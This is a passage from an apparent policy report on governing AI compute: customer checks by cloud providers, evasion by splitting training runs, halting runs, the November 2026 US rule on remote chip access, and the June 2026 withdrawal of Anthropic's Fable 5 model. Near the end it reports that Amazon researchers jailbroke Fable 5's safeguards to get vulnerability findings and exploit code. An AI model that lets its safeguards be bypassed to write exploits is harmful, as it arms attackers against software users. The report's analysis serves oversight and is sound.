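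| Readings from the machines, such as power use and network traffic | Whether chips are working together, and probably whether they are training a model or serving users | What data went into the model and what the model can do |
| The customer's programs and data | The purpose and content of the work | Little, but providers promise not to look |

Billing records are the most reliable part of any scheme, because customers can hardly falsify them and providers need them anyway. The readings of chip activity and network traffic in the third row are more informative. Training a leading model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world, while chips that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found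 that they often already collected such readings to keep their equipment running well.

Software can learn to sort jobs by these patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, researchers used readings from more than 3,000 AI jobs to tell ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so sorting jobs on a commercial cloud would be harder. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a provider classified 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were training runs it must legally report, a 5% error rate would lead it to flag about 50 other jobs along with the ten. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the software to check the declarations, and having people follow up on doubtful cases.

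Confidential computing, which can keep a provider from seeing a customer's work, might also help with verification. Some chips have a sealed area where a program can run and produce a certificate about itself. A developer could use such a certificate to prove that it had run a required safety test, without revealing the model. Nobody had fully tried this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

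Customers who want to avoid oversight can try to disguise a job, hide behind another company, or divide a project so that every part stays below the threshold. Disguises usually make the chips work less efficiently, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. A provider can fairly easily spot a project spread over its own data centers, but if the project is split between companies, each sees only its own share of the operations. Heim and colleagues advise providers to check the rate of operations as well as the total, because a customer that uses each provider briefly still needs a very large cluster during that time.

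Providers could also compare their customer lists. They are wary of sharing such information because of competition law, but American authorities have said that a well-designed exchange about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns. With a technique called private set intersection, two companies can find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

Experts disagree about how well a compute threshold works when developers split up a job. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above the current models, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to hide the next one, and few such providers exist. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that several members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology,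 a think tank, were more pessimistic. They thought that if a sensitive job could run on about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it.

One view counts providers and the other counts clusters. A single provider can have many clusters and accounts, so finding ten clusters is much easier than finding ten providers. A provider that reliably links the accounts on its own service would remove most of this difference. Heim and colleagues' argument is also strongest for the largest projects, since a run only two or three times the threshold would need far fewer than ten hosts. But lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would cover anyone who rents 2,000 H100s for 145 days, and Tang and Tran point out that the extra scrutiny would fall mainly on lawful users, such as academic researchers and start-ups.

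### Objections on privacy and cost

In January 2024 the US government proposed a rule much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. It would have made American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers, however little compute they used. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand documents from Americans too, to find out which customers were foreign. Providers would also have to store foreign customers' addresses, payment details and a log of every visit to the account for a long time, which might violate the European Union's data protection law. When a foreign customer's project could produce a dangerous AI model, the provider would have to give the government information that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, forbids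 it to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process.

Supporters of checks reply that a high threshold would avoid most of these problems. Egan and Heim's scheme would leave small customers alone and rely on billing data that providers already hold. Heim and colleagues add that European data protection law mainly protects individuals and restricts information about companies much less. These replies answer the objections about ordinary users, but not the one about disclosure. Requiring providers to report customers without a subpoena would conflict with the Stored Communications Act whatever the customer's size, so Congress might have to make an exception. The replies are also weaker if the threshold has to be lowered to catch projects that are split up.

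Customer checks could be expensive for cloud providers, as they are for banks. Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim expected a far smaller bill for cloud providers because only a few very large ones, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could host a run above the threshold. That assumption is weaker now that younger companies specializing in AI chips have taken a growing share of the market. A start-up with one big cluster has less experience with legal checks than Microsoft and more reason to avoid losing a big customer.

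In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade association i2Coalition asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about the AI models they train. This would save providers nearly all the work of checking, but the government would have to take customers at their word. A false certification would, however, make a dishonest customer easier to prosecute.

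Strict checks in one country may also send customers to another. This is less of a problem for banks because the Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7, sets common standards and publicly names countries that fall short. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for compute. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips depend on a country's cooperation, but warn that this could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making chips.

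### Halting a training run

A provider can stop a customer's machines within minutes, but a government needs legal power to order it to halt a particular training run. When Heim and colleagues examined US law in 2024, the government had no general power of this kind. It could have required providers to cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but nothing explicitly allowed it to stop a foreign developer because its model might cause harm later. These powers did not apply to American developers, because the emergency law behind them covers only foreign persons. The government used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from American developers, but the act gives it no clear means of checking the information it receives.

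Heim and colleagues conclude that the government would need new authority. Rules would have to state when a developer may use compute at a given scale, and developers would need a way to appeal and to correct violations. Regulators and providers would need a formal channel for orders and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, a provider that received an urgent request would have to either ignore it or break its contract with the customer.

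The provider would also have to find the right machines. A large training run is easier to locate than most jobs because it occupies a big block of connected chips for weeks, so the provider could stop that cluster and leave the customer's other services running. But if the government knew only that a developer was training a model with certain abilities, the provider couldn't tell from outside which cluster was being used to train it.

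Halting a 20,000-chip run for a week on a false suspicion would waste $16.8 million in rent, at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, and would also delay the developer. Refusing compute until the developer proves it has the necessary approval costs much less, because neither side has yet committed the chips. Heim and colleagues put this first among their forms of enforcement and reserve pausing for runs that exceed their approved size, models that are causing harm, and developers on the Entity List.

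Halting a run at one provider may only interrupt it. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from more than one cloud company, so either could set aside less important jobs on a cluster it already rents from another provider and continue the run there from its last checkpoint, if that cluster is big enough. To be effective, an order would have to reach all of a developer's providers at the same time. The US government could do that for OpenAI and Anthropic because their main providers are American, but only if it knew where the developer was renting.

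When a developer such as Google trains a model on its own chips, no outside company can verify the work or refuse to supply the computing power. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to such a company as if it were its own customer, with government inspections and rewards for whistleblowers replacing an independent provider's checks. Inspectors also need to know that a data center exists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the example above has a fifth of that capacity, so its owner would not have had to report it. Yet that cluster could pass the order's threshold for training runs in less than five months.

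### Clouds with a stake in the developers

Several cloud companies have invested in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. If such a provider halted a customer's run, it would lose some of its investment's value as well as the rent, so it needs a stronger reason to act. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these partnerships, because both companies profit from rapid progress. They suggest closer outside scrutiny, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and possibly limits on the partnerships.

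The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opened an inquiry into the three partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published a report a year later. The cloud companies had acquired rights to a share of the developers' equity and revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Some agreements also gave the investor consultation rights or some control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change providers and for rivals to obtain compute.

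These findings suggest that an investor with access to a developer's technical information can more easily notice a broken rule than an ordinary provider, which sees only bills and machine readings. But the investor has less reason to report it.

Developers have since become less dependent on a single investor. OpenAI is no longer tied to Microsoft's cloud, so no single provider can stop all its work, but some of its providers would lose less than Microsoft if that work were delayed. The Commission's staff examined agreements made before this change, so their description of exclusive rights may be out of date.

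A provider that competes with its customer faces the opposite temptation and might be too quick to report the customer or suspend its run. Google rents compute to Anthropic and sells competing models, and SpaceX both rents out compute and has its own AI laboratory. The information such a provider gathered while checking could also reveal its rival's plans. If providers could halt runs on their own suspicion, they could use that power against competitors. The temptation would be smaller if only a regulator could order a halt and staff with no part in the provider's model business handled the checks.

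### The law in late 2026

The US effort began on January 19, 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Secretary to propose that providers also report foreign customers who train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined both requirements in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 29, 2024).

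American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run written customer identification programs and report any transaction that could lead to a foreign customer training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction, which included being aware of a high probability of one, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs.

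On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which contained the instruction behind the reports on AI training. The basis for identity checks survived because it was in a separate order that Trump had issued in 2021. But the draft rule had not become law by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) reports that in June 2026 American cloud providers still had "no binding obligation" to verify their customers' identities or share that information with the government. The article assumes that providers collect some information about large customers, but considers this no substitute for a formal system.

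The European Union's AI Act places its duties on those who develop, supply and use AI systems. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act doesn't require the cloud company renting out the chips to identify the developer or confirm the number, so the Commission initially relies on the developer's own count. EU and US sanctions forbid companies to serve listed people and organizations, which gives providers a reason to screen names, but the sanctions don't require checks on who is training AI models.

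Some pressure to identify customers now comes from the chip trade. In November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator can't meet that condition without knowing where its customers come from. A new American export rule that took effect on November 19 requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data center's customers come from China or other restricted countries, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Neither measure requires a provider to identify an American developer or report what the developer trains.

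## The American rule on remote access to advanced chips

Until late 2026, American export law controlled where advanced chips went but did little to limit who used them after delivery. A company in Shanghai could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

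### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

The US Commerce Department's export bureau had long advised that its rules did not cover renting out compute, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes this advice.

In October 2023 the bureau began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer get around the ban by shipping chips to its own data center in Singapore. But the 2023 rule didn't mention renting, and Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips in other people's data centers. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular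 top-ten importers of AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest.

Known rentals include INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Tencent also uses 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia through the American company Oracle, and that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents chips in Thailand and Europe.

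The bureau had dealt with remote users in one earlier rule, the January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. That rule applied to chip sales to China and required the buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. It did not cover rentals in other countries.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had planned a much broader system. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and capped the total for many countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have been exempt from the license requirement. Buyers in many other countries could have received chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's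 measure of a chip's power, of up to 26,900,000 each year without a license, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest cloud companies could have applied for a single authorization to build data centers around the world, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

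In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that for 18 months chip suppliers didn't know which parts of the old system still applied. The November 2026 rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

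The Diffusion Rule would have controlled chips mainly by where they went and how many a country already had. Its replacement lets chips go to most countries with few limits and regulates who may rent them there.

### What needs a license

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, while the bureau was still collecting comments. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a foreign data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The rule also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

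A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese.

The bureau also counts compute that reaches a restricted company through someone else. A data center may need a license if its customer is a European company that trains models for a Chinese one, or merely provides models to it, for example by selling access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centers may therefore have to ask about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the answers.

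The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning data centers that share work and data over a network and operate as one. An operator can't avoid the rule by placing 200 chips in each of five buildings and connecting them. But if ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the same data center, it isn't clear whether the operator must count their chips together. Each customer's chips total 3,600,000 TPP, well below the threshold, but the combined total is three times the permitted amount.

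The rule makes an exception for recommender systems, the software that online stores and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show. The system must do nothing else, and one that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to the bureau. The bureau explains that recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security, but the same chips can run a recommender at one time and train a language model at another. To confirm that a customer runs only recommenders, an operator would need to see what is running on the chips, and most providers promise not to look. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the exception may not last. The rule's preamble suggests that operators already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and will then need a license,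 which contradicts the text of the exception.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month what they have shipped and to whom. A similar requirement applies to shipments to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and has warned that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

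### Working out the threshold

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The number of H100s that reaches the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach it sooner, as the National Law Review calculates:

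| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The test depends on how many chips a customer can use, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how heavily the customer uses them, as it would under the compute accounting described earlier. The length of the rental doesn't matter either, so someone who rents 758 H100s for a week passes the threshold just like someone who rents them for five years.

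To see what such a cluster can do, suppose it runs all year at 35% of peak speed. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the total is

7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is a little below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which a developer has to notify the European Commission. The threshold in President Biden's revoked order was 10<sup>26</sup>, and a run of that size would take 12 years on this cluster.

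The threshold is much lower than it would need to be to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad. A cluster that can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year has about 145 million TPP. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan have 540 million and could complete such a run in 14 weeks. INF Tech's chips have about 83 million if they match the B200, which is too little to complete such a run in a year but nearly seven times the actual threshold. The rule therefore covers medium-sized AI companies as well as China's leading developers. It also covers companies that only run models for their users, and the bureau wrote that it wanted to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models.

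A low threshold also makes it harder to split up a large job. To match a cluster of 145 million TPP while staying below the threshold at each site, a developer would need at least 13 data centers that don't count as linked. If it connected them itself to train one model, the operators might not know that their data centers were being used together. Several members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group thought a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch such projects, and 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> is roughly that much lower than 10<sup>26</sup>.

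The drawback is that the rule covers many ordinary businesses. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, a customer would pay $33 million a year for 758 H100s, which a well-funded start-up or a large bank could afford. In May 2025 the bureau had advised exporters to look closely at data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, including their servers and cooling.

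### What sellers and operators have to find out

Under the older controls, a cloud company faced less legal risk if it didn't ask its customers questions. The new rule removes much of that advantage for foreign data centers by regulating the companies that sell them chips.

A seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a restricted rental, which under the export regulations includes being aware that one is highly probable. To show that it lacks this knowledge, the seller has to collect information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know about a restricted rental and has to resolve the doubt before it ships.

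This lets the bureau enforce customer checks on companies it has no direct contact with. A cloud company in Jakarta may never deal with an American official, but it needs chips, and the seller now has to demand its customer records. The arrangement resembles the know-your-customer schemes researchers had proposed for cloud providers, except that the legal duty starts with the hardware seller. The checks are also narrower, since a seller has to find out whether customers have ties to restricted countries but can ignore a Canadian company that trains a dangerous model for itself.

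The checks may also change rental contracts. Katten advises data centers to prohibit restricted companies from using the service, prohibit customers from reselling to them, and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate customers. Data centers that follow this advice will be able to cut off a customer without breaking the contract, even in the middle of a seven-year reservation.

### Chips that are already abroad

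The rule still applies after delivery. Suppose a Thai cloud company buys 1,000 B200s with a license and rents them to hospitals and banks in Thailand. A year later it offers 400 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The chips would not move or change owner, but the customer would get access to 14,400,000 TPP, so the Thai company would need a new license before starting the service. The bureau treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer of the chips. The same applies if the Thai company bought the chips secondhand and had no part in importing them. Sellers must now warn buyers of this in writing.

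Operators that were already renting a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies got 90 days to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline falls on February 17, 2027, and points out that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. The bureau could therefore end a rental by taking too long to decide. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

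The bureau reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. It could approve Tencent's rental in Japan outright, or on condition that the operator report how Tencent uses the chips. Even if it approves every application, it will learn from them which Chinese companies are renting chips, where, and on what scale. No American agency could previously require foreign operators to supply this information.

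An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". Its chips will keep working, but it may not be able to buy more. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, because Nvidia's next chips are worth more to it than one group of customers. A company that built a single data center for a single Chinese client has less to lose in the short run. Giving up the client would leave the building empty, while keeping the client may mean doing without new chips for the three or four years until its present ones wear out.

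### Why data centers in the United States fall outside the rule

The rule applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in a Virginia data center has gone through none of these. This rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 B200s in Virginia, but the operator would need a license to rent it 400 in Frankfurt. The rule has no exception for American companies' data centers abroad, so Oracle would need a license to keep renting a large number of advanced chips to Tencent in Southeast Asia.

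This is close to what RAND recommended, since Chinese customers would rent from providers under U.S. jurisdiction. The rule probably wasn't designed for that, because the gap follows from the limits of export law. According to the bureau's summary, the aim is to keep companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models, and the location of the data center shouldn't matter for that. If many Chinese developers moved their rentals to the United States, the government would have to stop them with other powers, such as the Entity List or the controls on U.S. persons, which cover only some customers and uses.

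### The dispute over legal authority

The bureau's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. After advising for years that renting out computing power was not an export, the bureau could not easily call it one, so it regulates how the chips are used. A chip remains subject to American export rules after it leaves the country, and those rules already forbid certain uses. The bureau added large rentals to Chinese companies to the forbidden uses. An operator that begins such a rental puts its chips to a new use, and the export regulations already count a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer, which supports the bureau's claim that it can regulate these rentals.

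WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act allows all of this. If the license requirement falls on providing compute itself, the bureau is regulating a service by foreign companies and contradicting its own advice. The bureau had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 act to cover foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

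The bureau's position is strongest for new sales. A seller that ships 1,000 chips to a data center it knows will rent them to a Chinese developer is exporting goods for a forbidden use, which export controls normally cover. The position is weaker when an operator already owns the chips and only takes on a new customer, and weakest for rentals that began before the rule. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't say which prohibition the licenses for existing operators would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may get around this problem, since the bureau can refuse to license later shipments without proving that the rental itself broke the law.

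The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of these questions. Because it covers cloud access whether or not anyone has shipped a chip abroad, it might also let the bureau restrict rentals from data centers in the United States.

The administration may have been divided over the rule. In a 2026 press release, the bureau said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, apparently to assign responsibility for it to them. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue it.

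Foreign operators may never test the question in court. An operator that sued the bureau would still need American chips during the case, and the bureau would decide its license applications.

### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

The bureau went further in the preamble to the rule, where it claimed that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China "has never been limited" to chips that Chinese companies receive. On this reading, the control also covered cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than 50% of a data center's compute. The bureau advised companies that had violated the requirement to report their violations.

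This older test is separate from the new threshold and has no minimum size. If a data center has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese start-up, it is far below 12,000,000 TPP, but the start-up uses more than half of the compute. On the bureau's reading, the seller of the chips therefore needed a license if it knew of the plan. A data center that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese companies does not trigger the older test, but it exceeds the new threshold several times over.

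The National Law Review calls the claim retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". The words "for an entity" are broad enough to include chips that someone buys on a Chinese company's behalf, and a data center built for a single Chinese tenant comes close to that. This reading is also compatible with the bureau's advice that renting out compute isn't an export, because the violation would be shipping the chips, not providing the later service. But cloud companies had good reason to believe such rentals were legal. The bureau told them the service fell outside its rules, announced in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited cloud services to China, and asked Congress for new powers.

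A company that ran such a data center now has to decide whether to report itself. It would be admitting to a violation that it might successfully contest, but it may lose the bureau's goodwill by staying silent, just when it needs a license. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before reporting anything.

### Nvidia's limit and the first reactions

Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. In the summer of 2026 it began requiring cloud companies to do at least 51% of their business with customers outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, which relies on the Financial Times. Sales staff passed on the condition verbally, and it applies only to new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia has also cut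 the number of Asian businesses that may buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

The 51% condition would keep Chinese customers' share of a data center's compute just below half, the level at which the bureau considers them its main users. Meeting the condition doesn't ensure compliance with the new rule. An operator with 10,000 B200s that rents 4,900 of them to Chinese companies would meet Nvidia's condition, but if those customers are counted together, they have 176 million TPP, almost 15 times the threshold.

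A cloud company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was already hard to find enough customers outside China and the United States. China's foreign ministry called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

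Within a week of the rule taking effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips had told specialist cloud companies that they would not supply any that rent to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC. This goes beyond both the rule and Nvidia's condition. Refusing is the simplest way for a seller to comply, because checking whether an operator's Chinese customers stay below 12,000,000 TPP takes work and leaves the seller liable for mistakes. The seller also loses little by refusing, since other buyers want the chips. But a Chinese business that rents 50 chips to design furniture, which the rule allows, could lose its supplier just as Tencent could.

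Chinese companies that can't rent also have more reason to smuggle. American rules ban Nvidia's B300 chips from China. A rack of them sells for about $600,000 on the world market, but reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, before the remote access rule. Earlier that year, American prosecutors charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China.

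## How access to a hosted model is withdrawn

A customer of a hosted model can only send requests, and the supplier decides each time whether to answer, whereas a customer that rents chips runs its own programs on them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

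### Where a supplier can refuse service

Every request to a hosted model names the model and carries a key or login that identifies an account. The supplier can refuse a request based on either the model or the account.

| What the supplier blocks | What it has to know | How the block goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Which account broke the rules | The customer opens another account under a different name |
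| A country or region | Where the user is, judging by internet address, phone number or payment card | Users route their traffic through another country |
| Companies with certain owners | Who owns each customer | Owners hide behind front companies, and small customers rarely have to show documents |
| A model version | Nothing about the customers | Every user loses the model |
| One kind of request | What the user is asking for | A filter misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones |

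A supplier that also sells a model through cloud companies has to end access there too. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, Amazon's customers could get Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, through Bedrock or through a platform that Anthropic runs and Amazon bills for. Amazon runs Bedrock, which keeps customers' data on Amazon's infrastructure. Anthropic has to ask Amazon to withdraw a model from Bedrock.

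Withdrawing access to a hosted model is easier than withdrawing compute. A cloud company can disable an account within minutes, but it also has to stop machines in the middle of a job and decide what happens to the customer's stored files. A model supplier only has to stop answering requests. Its customers can send their next request to a different model, so it has less reason to give notice.

A government also has fewer companies to deal with when it withdraws a hosted model than when it cuts off rented compute. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centers in many countries, and it gave operators already renting to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license. To withdraw Anthropic's models, Commerce sent a single letter to Anthropic, an American company.

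### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

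Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon then called officials in Washington, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic and resells its models, so it had more reason than most companies to stay quiet. Heim and colleagues had feared that cloud companies would help cover up problems at developers they had invested in, but Amazon reported this one.

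At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to provide either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

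Anthropic later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would have cut off Americans overseas and left access for foreign nationals in the United States. Nationality is even harder to verify for business accounts. When a company builds a chatbot on Claude, the requests carry the company's key, so Anthropic may know nothing about the person typing.

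Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the letter arrived, Amazon posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The outage tracker Pingoru reproduces the notice in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its strongest public model until that week. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so most customers could go back to the models they had used before. The loss would have been much greater a year later, once companies had built products around the model. Some users were still seriously affected. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the withdrawn models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues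 US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the order by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organizations, all American, including major companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic now had to check only whether an organization was on the list, which Lutnick could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Such a list works for a hundred institutions, but it couldn't have restored access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to the general public.

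On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

### What Anthropic agreed to

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the version given by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, in which officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, without an order, and Anthropic refused. The letter then made refusal much riskier. Anthropic would have faced penalties, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public after its latest funding round valued it at $965 billion. Investors would not have welcomed a long fight over whether it could sell its best product.

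Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that sued the government over the shutdown on behalf of an Anthropic customer, notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain secret.

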